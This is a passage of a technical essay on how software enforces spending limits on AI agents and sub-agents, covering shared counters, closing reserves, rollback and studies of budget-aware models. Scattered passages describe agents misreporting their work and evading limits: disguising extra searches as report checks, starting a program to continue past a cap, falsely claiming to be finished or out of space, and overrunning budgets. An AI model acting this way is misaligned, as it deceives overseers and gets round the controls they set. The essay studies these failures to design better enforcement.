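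Some software makes it easy to miss some of the sub-agents' usage. In Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, a limit attached to a sub-agent applies afresh each time the main agent calls it. A sub-agent with a limit of 500,000 tokens could therefore use five million over ten calls. A limit on the whole test would still cap the total, because Inspect counts tokens towards every limit in force. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that one of the toolkit's usage figures leaves out sub-agents, while its total cost includes them. An enforcer that relied on that usage figure would count only the main agent's usage, so the sub-agents could use up the budget without triggering the limit.

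### Five sub-agents and four dollars

Even a counter that covers every agent can fail when several of them use it at once. Suppose the run has spent $6 of its $10 and five sub-agents are each about to spend $3. All five read the counter at nearly the same moment, see that $4 is left, and go ahead. Together they spend $15, so the run costs $21.

The counter may not even show the overspending afterwards. If each sub-agent subtracts its $3 from the $4 it read and writes back the result, the counter shows $1 remaining. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with two copies of a counter. The last unit can be spent once from each copy, and both copies then show that none is left.

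Programmers call this a race because the result depends on the order in which the agents act. One fix, which reservations already require, is to check the counter and deduct the money in a single step. A lock does this by letting only one agent use the counter at a time. The first sub-agent deducts its $3, and the other four find only $1 left and have to stop.

The other solution is to divide the $4 in advance into separate budgets that no agent can copy. Each of the five sub-agents gets 80 cents, and there is no shared number to misread. This is just as safe, but no sub-agent can start a $3 job, so the whole $4 may go unspent.

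Khan tested both fixes with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The table's unit is a thousandth of a cent. A call normally cost 23 units, and the protected versions set aside 31 units before each call.

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to call | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
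| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate slices (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate slices (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unprotected version exceeded its cap in every run, while the three protected versions, one of them tested at two caps, never did. The locked Rust counter spent only one unit because Khan used a much shorter prompt for it. As in his single-agent test, the 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the race condition works, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

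With a cap of 60, each sub-agent's slice was only 20 units, so none could reserve the 31 it needed. With the lock, one sub-agent got through and the other two were refused immediately. If those two had waited for the first call to finish, its 8 unused units would have returned to the counter, leaving 37, enough for a second call. An enforcer should therefore make a request wait if units reserved for another call might soon be returned.

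Khan also varied the cap and found that the unprotected version overshot only when three calls together used more than the cap. With a cap of 69 units or more, it stayed within the limit. A developer who tested it with a large budget would not notice the fault until a run came close to its limit.

Khan's Rust library has an advantage with sub-agents that it lacked with a single agent. He wrote the faulty pattern in three ways using the library's budgets, and the compiler rejected all three. But he acknowledges that the locked Python counter kept to the cap equally well. The type system does protect against a programmer who forgets the lock, but most of the projects he studied use Python, where a correctly written lock is the practical solution.

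### Deciding who gets what

Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a budget among sub-agents. The main agent can give every sub-agent the same amount, which makes sense when the difficulty of each part of the task is unknown. It can divide the budget in proportion to the expected work. Or each sub-agent can request an amount, up to a ceiling, and a coordinator decides how much to grant.

In all three cases, they suggest keeping back 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With a weight w_j for the expected work of sub-agent j, its share is

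b_j = (B − reserve) × w_j / Σ w_k.

If the battery-recycling agent reserves 15% of its $10, it has $8.50 for its sub-agents. Dividing that equally among five countries gives each sub-agent $1.70. If one country's rules seem likely to take three times as much work as each of the others', that country's sub-agent gets $3.64 and the other four get $1.21 each.

Dividing a task can also buy more steps for the same money, because each sub-agent resends only its own history. At the prices used earlier, $1.70 buys 22 steps, so the five sub-agents can take a total of 110 steps for $8.50. A single agent could take only 56 steps for $10. The advantage shrinks if all five have to read the same background material, and the budget must also cover the main agent's work of reading and combining their findings.

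The best division of a shared budget gives more to the agents that will make the best use of it, who are not always the ones with the hardest work. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates such a division for five agents sharing 12,000 output tokens. Its method favours agents that need more tokens to become reliable, and beats both an equal division and two simple proportional ones. But it requires knowing how each agent's reliability rises with its budget, which someone comparing recycling rules for the first time does not know.

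It is more realistic to make a rough division and correct it as the work proceeds. Under Ye and Tan's scheme, a sub-agent that finishes returns its unused money to a shared pool, so the amount available is

reserve + Σ (b_j − c_j),

where the sum covers the sub-agents that have finished. If one of the five spends 50 cents of its $1.70, another can use the remaining $1.20. There is some evidence that such corrections help. *EULER* (2026), which describes a system of agents for mathematical research, compared a single division of the budget with one that changed after each round of tests. The total was the same, but the version with changes solved two more problems. In a separate comparison of models, the system solved between 9 and 13 on average, so a gain of two is worth having.

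A shared counter avoids the need to divide the budget, but it favours whichever agent acts fastest. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents shared a budget of five cents. They spent four cents in total and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. One agent took almost half the calls by arriving first. An agent stuck in a loop could have taken nearly all of them, whereas with separate slices it could have used up only its own.

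The two methods can work together. The main agent could let its five sub-agents share $8.50 while limiting each to $3. The individual limits add up to $15, but the shared counter still stops the group at $8.50. A sub-agent whose country needs more work can then spend more than an equal share, but a broken sub-agent can't spend the whole budget.

### The research pipeline

Ye and Tan tested their conservation law on 50 research topics in technology, science, business, health and society. For each topic, a researcher agent gathered material, an analyser looked for patterns and a reporter wrote up the results. The three agents shared at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The agents also received messages about their budgets. For comparison, Ye and Tan ran the same pipeline without limits.

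The paper reports no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials. However, the rule enforced when allocating tokens was that the agents' budgets must not add up to more than 100,000. Software can guarantee this by adding up the budgets before any agent starts work, but that doesn't guarantee that each agent stays within its budget. In one of these trials, the runaway agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000.

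An overshoot of that size could push the whole run past its cap. If the other two agents had slices totalling 60,000 tokens and used them fully, the run would have used 116,000. A reserve at the top of Ye and Tan's suggested range, 15,000 tokens, would not have covered the extra 16,000. The problem could be worse with many sub-agents in parallel, since each might overshoot on its last call.

Reserving tokens for every call in advance would close this gap. An enforcer that checks only afterwards can still limit the effect of an overshoot by counting actual use against the run's total and shrinking the slices of agents that have not started. Ye and Tan's formula for the shared pool shrinks them automatically if the enforcer also applies it to agents that exceed their budgets, because b_j − c_j is then negative. After the 16,000-token overshoot, the remaining agents would have 44,000 tokens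 to share instead of 60,000.

The limits also seemed to make the results more consistent. The variance in quality, as judged by several language models, was nearly 27 times lower than without limits, mostly because of one disastrous run in the unlimited group. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower, and Ye and Tan put the probability of any real reduction at 88.5%.

### Docker's shared budgets

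In Docker's tool for running agents, a developer sets up a shared budget by giving it a name and listing that name under each agent that should draw on it. In Docker's example, the main agent and a researcher share a budget called "shell-work", which lets them spend three cents in total. Docker explains that if each agent had its own copy of the budget, a run could multiply its allowance by starting more agents.

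An agent can draw on several budgets at once. The researcher in the example also has one minute of working time under a budget called "research", which the main agent doesn't use. A developer can add a budget for the whole run, which covers every sub-agent, and the first budget to run out stops the run. If someone misspells a budget's name, the tool reports an error at the start instead of letting the agent run without that limit. Calls that shorten an agent's history also count toward its budgets, according to a fuller version of Docker's page.

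This is a good implementation of the conservation rule, with two weaknesses. Docker checks spending between turns, so a run can exceed its cap. In Docker's sample message, a run with a cap of 3 cents stopped at 3.12. The second weakness is that when a budget that applies only to the researcher runs out, the whole run ends, even if the main agent has plenty of money left to write a report from the material already gathered. Inspect handles this better when the main agent calls a sub-agent as a tool. If the sub-agent reaches its limit, Inspect reports this to the main agent, which carries on.

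Other products have adopted shared totals. Anthropic's session budgets count the cost of every thread in a session. According to *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026), in August 2026 a test version of OpenAI's coding agent added a single token count for all the agents in a session, and it stops them when the count reaches the limit.

### Moving money during a run

Returning unused money is safe only if the money really is unused. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a user authorises two payments and the main agent assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats A as having failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses the returned allowance to make another payment. Then A's payment goes through, and the user has paid three times.

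No waiting period can prevent this, because the enforcer can't tell a lost request from a slow reply. It has to treat A's allowance as spent unless the payment service confirms that the payment did not happen and can't happen later. Zhang's software treats unanswered model calls the same way.

With that precaution, moving unspent money between sub-agents keeps the budget setter's promise, because the run still can't cost more than $10. But each sub-agent's slice can now be raised, so the soft budget constraint can reappear inside the run, as the main agent keeps adding money to a comparison that is nearly finished. The main agent has only so much to lend, though, like the small bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. Giving more to one sub-agent leaves less for the others, so the worst outcome is that the $10 is divided badly.

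Permissions need stricter treatment than money. Suppose one sub-agent can read a company's confidential plans and another can send a single email. If the main agent moves the email allowance to the first sub-agent, the run can still send only one email, but the risk is much greater because that email can now contain the plans. An enforcer can let money move freely within the cap, but it should leave each permission with the sub-agent that received it at the start.

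## What is lost when a run is stopped at its limit

When the agents sharing a budget use it up, the run ends with the work in whatever state it has reached. What the user loses depends on whether she starts a new run or gives up.

If she starts a new run, she pays again for any work that the first run didn't save. Suppose the first run cost a, and she can salvage work that would cost s to repeat. If cleaning up a half-changed system costs c and the delay costs d, the stop costs her

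a − s + c + d.

If she gives up, the money already spent drops out, because it would be gone even if the run had continued. She loses a result worth v but avoids the further cost b of finishing it. With s now standing for whatever the unfinished work is worth to her, the stop costs

v − b − s + c.

The earlier task needed another $100 to produce a $150 result when it reached its limit. Stopping it there loses $50, the value of the result minus the cost of finishing, if the unfinished work is worthless and there is nothing to clean up.

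### A literature search and a database migration

Suppose an agent has to summarise 40 papers on battery recycling at 25 cents each, and its cap is $7.50. The enforcer stops it after 30 papers. If the agent saved each summary as it went, a new run can do the other ten for $2.50, the same amount they would have cost in the first run. If the user doesn't start a new run, she still has 30 summaries, which may be all she needs.

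Suppose an online shop wants to store its 1,000 prices in cents instead of dollars, so that the price of a $20 item changes from 20 to 2000. An agent spends one cent checking and converting each record, and a $6 cap stops it after record 600. If the shop's software still reads prices as dollars, it will charge $2,000 for a converted $20 item. If it now reads them as cents, it will sell the unconverted items for a hundredth of their price. The owner has to close the shop while an engineer restores the old prices. Restarting the agent from the first record would make things worse, because it would multiply the 600 converted prices by 100 again.

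If the engineer takes three hours at $100 an hour, and the shop loses $500 an hour in sales, the two stops compare like this:

| Part of the loss | Literature search | Price migration |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent before the stop | $7.50 | $6 |
| Less work that a new run can reuse | $7.50 | $0 |
| Clean-up | $0 | $300 |
| Delay | A few minutes | $1,500 |
| Total | Almost nothing | $1,806 |

Another $4 would have finished the migration.

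Stopping the literature search loses little only because the agent saved its summaries. *EnvOpt* (2026), an experiment in making coding agents work in fewer steps, discards everything an agent has done if the agent reaches its 40-step limit. This loss is avoidable, since the software collects finished work directly from the agent's files and could collect unfinished work the same way.

In practice, agents vary in how much of a task they have completed when a run is stopped. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 82 engineering assignments, each with a checklist of requirements. Failed runs had met an average of 51% of the checklist with GPT-5.4 and 38% with GLM-5.1, though these runs ended after five failed submissions in a row, not at a budget limit. In *WorldLeague* (2026), which tests models on physical tasks, 201 attempts ran out of budget, and 170 of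 them earned no credit.

Sometimes the agent has done most of the work but has not yet produced any output. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave agents long web tasks with a cap of 100 steps. With Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models, 100 steps cost about $2.50 and took about half an hour. It reached the cap on 39% of tasks. In six of the 12 runs that scored zero, it had kept gathering information and written nothing in the document it was supposed to produce.

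### Saving progress

The simplest protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work from which a later run can continue. For a research agent, a file of notes may be enough. An agent that changes software needs a copy of the software files as well as its own history. Otherwise, the history may include edits that no longer exist.

Checkpoints are fairly quick to make and restore. *ToolSched* (2026), a system for running many agents' tools on one computer, made a checkpoint for each of 1,946 commands. This added 54 milliseconds to a command on average, and returning to a checkpoint took 1.7 seconds. Each checkpoint took up about 600 megabytes, so a long run might have to delete old ones.

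Resuming a run instead of starting over saves the most energy when the run stopped late. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ways of recovering after a tool failed. After late failures, going back to the start of the interrupted turn used 20% less energy per completed goal than starting over (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). After early failures, the saving was only 3% and could easily have been due to chance. A run that reaches its cap has used its whole budget, so the late failures are the better comparison.

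Resuming from a checkpoint can also repeat actions, because the checkpoint doesn't record what happened on other people's computers. If the enforcer stops an agent after it pays a bill but before the next checkpoint, a new run that continues from the last checkpoint will pay the bill again. Banks can catch duplicates by their reference numbers, but *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a model may generate a different number the second time, and the bank then treats the payment as new. None of the 12 agent toolkits it surveyed guarantees that a tool call happens exactly once. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore choose the reference number and save it before the agent pays.

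In the price migration, a checkpoint would let a new run continue at record 601. It wouldn't make the shop usable in the meantime.

### Making all the changes or none

Databases solve that problem with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either commits (makes permanent) or rolls back (undoes) as a whole. If the agent converts all 1,000 prices in one transaction and the enforcer stops it at record 600, the database restores the old prices, the shop stays open, and the owner loses $6 instead of $1,806.

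She could avoid losing even the $6 by having the agent write the new prices in a separate column. The shop would keep using the old column until all 1,000 were ready, then switch. If the run stopped at record 600, the shop would still work and the 600 conversions would be saved, but the next run would have to recheck any prices staff had changed since.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends transactions to an agent's whole task. The agent works on a temporary copy of its files, while emails and other outgoing actions wait in a queue. At the end, the software checks the file changes and queued actions together, then either copies the changes into the real folder and releases the queue, or discards both.

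They compared this with Git, a program for tracking changes to files, in 15 trials based on five scripted failures. After each rollback, they checked whether the task could continue.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median leftover differences | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

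Git's restore command left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed them but didn't repair changed file permissions. No language model took part in these trials, so they show that the mechanism works, but not how often agents need it. In a separate test on 45 workflows, managing the transactions took between 22% and 23% of the running time, excluding waits for human approval.

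This rollback uses no tokens, so the enforcer can do it after the budget has run out. But Chen and colleagues' system can't recall an email once the queue has released it, so its rollback is less complete than Ethereum's. Few agent systems offer even limited rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works.

### Compensating for a step, or leaving it until last

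Some actions can't wait in a queue. An agent planning a trip needs a confirmed flight before it books the hotel. If the run stops after both bookings, the software can cancel the hotel and then the flight. Database researchers call this arrangement a saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an action that compensates for it. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves the inputs and results of every step, so the software can still identify which booking to cancel if the agent that made it is no longer running.

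Compensating for a step may not fully undo it. A hotel may keep a fee when a booking is cancelled, and an email that someone has already read can't be taken back. The best protection for an irreversible step is to put it last, so that a run that stops early never reaches it.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues built software that enforces this order (*Atomix*, 2026). In their travel example, the agent books the flight, hotel and car immediately, and the software can cancel them later. When the agent sends the confirmation email, the software holds it in a queue, notifies the agent of this, and releases it only after everything else has succeeded.

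The researchers tested 500 workflows that broke off for reasons such as a failed tool or a timeout, so the emails in them should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of them. Software that relied on compensation sent 400, and software that replayed from checkpoints sent 200. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of workflows that succeeded. The result depends on labelling each action correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 it should have blocked.

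Atomix's advantage over replaying from checkpoints is less clear in ordinary recovery. On simulated customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 57% (17 of 30) without leaving errors behind, and replaying from checkpoints completed 53% (16 of 30). Six other methods completed between 0% and 7%.

Leaving irreversible steps until last doesn't fully work when there are two of them, because the agent might make a payment and then reach its limit before sending the receipt. An enforcer can prevent this by reserving enough budget for all the final steps before it allows the first. Other tasks need an irreversible step in the middle, such as emailing a supplier and using the reply, and a lot is still lost when those tasks are interrupted.

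### The closing reserve

An agent that stops without warning can't write down what it has learned. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj point out in *Bounded Loops* (2026) that the next run then starts from the same place with the same budget. A task too big for one run may never finish, however many runs the user pays for.

A closing reserve is a second amount, also fixed before launch, that the agent may spend only on saving its work, restoring a safe state and reporting what it did. The battery-recycling agent might have $9 for research and $1 for closing. At the earlier prices, it would stop searching after 53 steps instead of 56. Writing a 2,000-word report would then cost about 4 cents, plus 32 cents for the model to read the whole history first. Sending the model only the saved notes would cut the reading cost to a few cents.

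Using the reserve doesn't raise the limit, because the run can still spend at most $10 from launch to finish. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software limits time, and it subtracts the reserve from the stated limit. They reject the more obvious idea of granting one extra turn when the limit arrives, because the real limit would then be the stated one plus the length of that turn, which nobody could know beforehand. If a person cancels the run, the agent gets no closing turn, since that person wants it to stop at once.

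The reserve has to be large enough for the job. If the migration agent had to change prices back one at a time, at a cent each, undoing the work would cost as much as doing it. With $10 in total, it would have to stop at record 500 to be sure it could undo every change. If it made the changes inside a database transaction, it would need no reserve for undoing them.

An agent could abuse a closing reserve most easily by continuing to work, for example by running more searches and describing them as checks on its report. The person launching the agent could also label $9 of the $10 as closing money, which would make the limit on ordinary work meaningless. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict this second abuse by keeping the reserve below half of the total.

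To prevent the first, the enforcer has to restrict what the agent can do. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a rule under which the agent receives a single notice to wrap up when roughly 15% of the token budget remains, and can't use any tools afterwards. That is enough for an agent that only has to write an answer. A migration agent would still need a few tools, such as ones to save notes, run a rollback script that people wrote beforehand, and send the user a report. It shouldn't have a general command line, because it could use that to start a program that continues the task.

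### The code review experiment

These methods reduce the damage from a stop, but they don't produce the finished result. Ye and Tan measured how many results an agent system loses under limits on 70 short programming problems, 31 easy and 39 medium. One agent wrote code, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted every problem twice, once with limits and once with much looser ones.

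| | With limits | Without a token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Told about the budget? | Yes, with updates | No |
| Average tokens used | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The limits cut token use by 90%, and the agents solved 37 problems with the limits and 42 without them. If the limits had no effect on success, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), so the gap is not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard.

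That doesn't show that the limits were harmless, because the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. The 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from roughly 16 percentage points worse with limits to 2 points better, and the best estimate is still that the limits prevented about one success in eight.

Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on the value of a solved problem. They saved about 2.2 million tokens in total, or 436,000 for each problem lost. Even at $15 per million tokens, the higher of the two prices used earlier, the saving is only $6.54 per lost problem. A company that valued a working solution at $50 would be worse off, despite the 90% saving.

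The experiment also can't show what caused the saving, because the two versions differed in their prompts as well as their limits. The token cap almost certainly never stopped a run. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for token use under limits, and a single run that reached 50,000 tokens would have pushed the variance above 30 million. The saving must have come from the budget messages, the smaller number of rounds, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with the messages but no limits and one with the limits but no messages.

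In another of their experiments, on 50 logic puzzles, tighter settings came with a larger drop in the share solved. With 30 seconds per puzzle and no extended reasoning, the model solved 70%, and 26% of attempts ran out of time. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, it solved 86%, and 10% ran out of time. The p-value was about 0.05, and again two things changed at once, here the time limit and the amount of reasoning.

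### How success rises with the budget

Larger studies provide strong evidence that agents complete fewer tasks under tight limits. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million improved recent models' results on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's short hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least ten million tokens, which would cost $30 or more at the earlier prices without discounts.

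Each further gain costs more. In its work on hacking, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so going from $10 to $20 would help about as much as going from $20 to $40.

AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a single cap for every task cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

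Other studies also find tasks on which tokens used later in a run add little. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers agents that train other models. On a school mathematics test, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their first strategy instead of finding a better one. A larger allowance can even lower the success rate. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that success on web tasks rose from 24% to 32.5% as the reasoning allowance grew to 8,192 tokens, then fell to 26% at 16,384.

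These curves help estimate what one stop costs. Suppose agents finish 60% of tasks within $10 and 70% within $20, and every unfinished run is still going when it reaches the $10 cap. Another $10 would then rescue 10 of the 40 stopped runs in every hundred, or one in four. If F(B) is the share of tasks that agents finish within a budget of B, the chance that doubling the budget will rescue a stopped run is

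(F(2B) − F(B)) / (1 − F(B)).

If a result is worth $50, a one-in-four chance of getting it is worth $12.50, so spending up to another $10 is reasonable. If the result is worth $30, the same chance is worth $7.50, and stopping may be better. The formula for giving up should therefore multiply v, the value of a finished result, by this chance. Choosing the best cap requires weighing the same quantities before launch.

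The user might also do better with a fresh start than with a longer run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. All of them kept improving, but after some point, starting independent attempts and keeping the best result would have helped more than extending the current one. That point may come late on complicated work. *Infrathon* (2026) tested two models on six tasks in improving AI infrastructure, using the same total computing time for either one long run or several short ones. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems.

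## How models behave when they can see a budget running out

An agent needs a warning that the limit is near to write up its findings before the enforcer stops it. The budget setter therefore has to decide whether to show the model its remaining budget. The limit is the same either way, so this choice affects only how the model uses the budget.

One reason to show a model its remaining budget is that it can then plan its work, as a contract algorithm does when given its running time in advance. However, seeing the budget shrink might lead the model to rush, skip checks or claim to have finished when it hasn't. A visible budget can also lead the model to use more than it otherwise would, if it looks for ways to use what remains.

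### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget that the company was offering as a test feature in November 2026. The customer sets a number of tokens for everything the model does in response to one message, and the model receives a running countdown so that it can pace itself and end with a summary instead of stopping partway through.

The budget covers reasoning, tool requests, tool results and the text the model writes. Each token counts once, even though the customer's software resends the whole history at every step. In Anthropic's example, an agent checking code for security problems writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so its budget falls from 100,000 tokens to 81,000.

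The countdown therefore doesn't track spending. In the battery-recycling example, each step would use 2,000 tokens of a task budget, while the price of a step keeps rising. A task budget of 112,000 tokens would last 56 steps, as would a budget of $10, but with half the tokens left, the agent would have spent only about $2.65. An operator who wants the model to see how much money is left has to report the dollar amount herself.

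The smallest task budget that Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, or ten steps of that run. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and warns that the model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. It advises customers to add an enforced limit on the length of each reply, but that limit applies to one request at a time, so the two settings together don't cap a run with many requests. The customer can change the budget partway through a task, and a new message from the user starts a new budget. Task budgets don't work in Claude Code or with agents that run on Anthropic's servers, so customers can't combine them with the dollar limits on those products.

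### Does telling the model help?

The early evidence was discouraging. Ye and Tan base their warning about limits in prompts on *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In one example, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from that year, had to add up the hours in somebody's weekly activities. It wrote 258 tokens with no limit, 86 when the prompt asked for fewer than 50, and 157 when the prompt asked for fewer than 10. Han and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit produced a longer answer because the model stops following a limit it can't meet and returns to its usual length. They tested only single answers, and they neither showed the model a countdown nor enforced the limits.

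Results were better for agents that search the web. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After each step, some agents also saw how many of each they had left. Across three models and three sets of questions, showing the budget raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

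Agents that couldn't see the budget often stopped too soon. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool increased the average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. An agent that could see a limit of 10 was about as accurate as one with a hidden limit of 100, and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9. But at the same limit of 10, showing the agent its budget raised the cost from 5.2 cents to 6.8. The agent used more of its budget, which helps accuracy but doesn't save money.

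The agents also received advice on how to search at different budget levels and a reminder to use their resources well. Some of the gain may have come from that advice rather than from seeing the budget numbers.

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) used placebo prompts to deal with this problem in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They asked an open coding model to repair short Python programs with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some prompts stated the budget, while others contained a sentence of similar length saying that the task was one item in a batch of tests. Each group had 544 runs on the same 136 tasks.

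| What the prompt added | Did software enforce the cap? | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% |
| The budget | No | 76.5% |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% |
| The budget | Yes | 57.9% |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 points and cut the tokens used per repaired program by more than 90%. Telling the agents about the cap seemed to recover 4.4 of those points, but showing them an unrelated sentence as a placebo recovered 7.2. The announcement was therefore 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better. A countdown at every turn made no visible difference either. Agents that saw the countdown succeeded in 58.0% of runs, compared with 58.7% for agents that saw a meaningless log message at every turn.

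These two experiments can be reconciled, because an agent with two attempts at a short program has almost nothing to plan, while an agent with 100 searches has many choices to make. Nabi and colleagues tested small open models and acknowledge that stronger ones working on whole codebases might respond differently. Showing the budget is a reasonable default for long research tasks, although the measured gains are small and no test against a placebo has confirmed them.

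### Knowing what is left and knowing what is needed

A countdown shows a model how much budget is left, but not how much the rest of the task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate this need. They recorded agents solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions by searching, fixing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each recording up to successive points and asked the same model to estimate, as a range, how much more budget it would need to finish, or to declare the task impossible.

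In all four settings, each of the five models more often underestimated than overestimated the budget it still needed. In runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth.

Even late warnings were somewhat useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. But a model this optimistic can't be relied on to start writing up in time, so the enforcer, rather than the model, should decide when the closing reserve begins.

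### Training a model to keep to a budget

Developers can also train a model to work within a stated limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family to do this. The main tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation in which agents write code to carry out requests across everyday apps. At every turn, the prompt gave the total and remaining budget, in tokens, tool calls or steps.

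Before this training, the models made poor use of the information. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model finished 37% of tasks within the limit and the smaller one 19%. When given a token budget, the larger model exceeded it in more than half its runs.

The researchers compared several ways of rewarding the models. When they stopped every training run at its limit and rewarded only finished tasks, the models scored on average 7.6 points below the best method at each budget. When they let runs continue past the limit but gave those runs no reward, the gap was 3.3 points. Lamb and colleagues explain that the steps after the limit give the model examples of what to avoid, and a cutoff removes those examples. A cutoff also makes every training run comply, so compliance during training doesn't show that the model has learned to stop by itself.

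A harsher rule penalised every overrun, even when the agent finished the task. It generally produced the models that kept to their budgets best, but they fell 6.0 points short of the best method, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. Combining a penalty for any overrun with one that grew with the size of the overrun gave the smallest average gap, 2.9 points.

The better-trained models made more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with ten steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. A model trained only to finish tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. Most of the comparisons between reward methods rest on a single training run each, so the ranking of those methods is tentative.

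None of the methods produced perfect compliance, and the researchers conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff." Training can reduce how many runs reach the cap, but the enforcer still has to stop those that do.

### Finishing early

A model can overreact to a limit. In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to be running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Fortune (2025) reports that the model often had plenty of room left and gave precise but wrong estimates of how much. Cognition switched on a window of a million tokens but let the model use only 200,000, and the shortcuts stopped.

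That trick would be risky with a fixed budget. A model shown a $50 countdown when the real cap was $10 might work calmly, but the enforcer would stop it at $10 without warning.

People now call this behaviour "context anxiety", although the name describes what models write and do and isn't evidence that they feel anything. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in six models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes many more moves with each added disk. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. Yet in 73% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up and cited a lack of space, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

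Answers that expressed concern about space were 15 points less likely to be correct, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers that expressed it were 54% longer. The concern may not have caused either difference, since an answer could include it because the attempt was already going badly. The models had no countdown, so the study shows they can stop early without seeing a budget.

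Newer models still differ in how they react to a visible limit. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, showed four models how full their context windows were and let them replace old history with summaries. With a 64,000-token window, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while the other three usually made room and carried on. With small windows, Opus 5.5 also scored lower than it did when software shortened its history automatically, which is consistent with finishing too soon.

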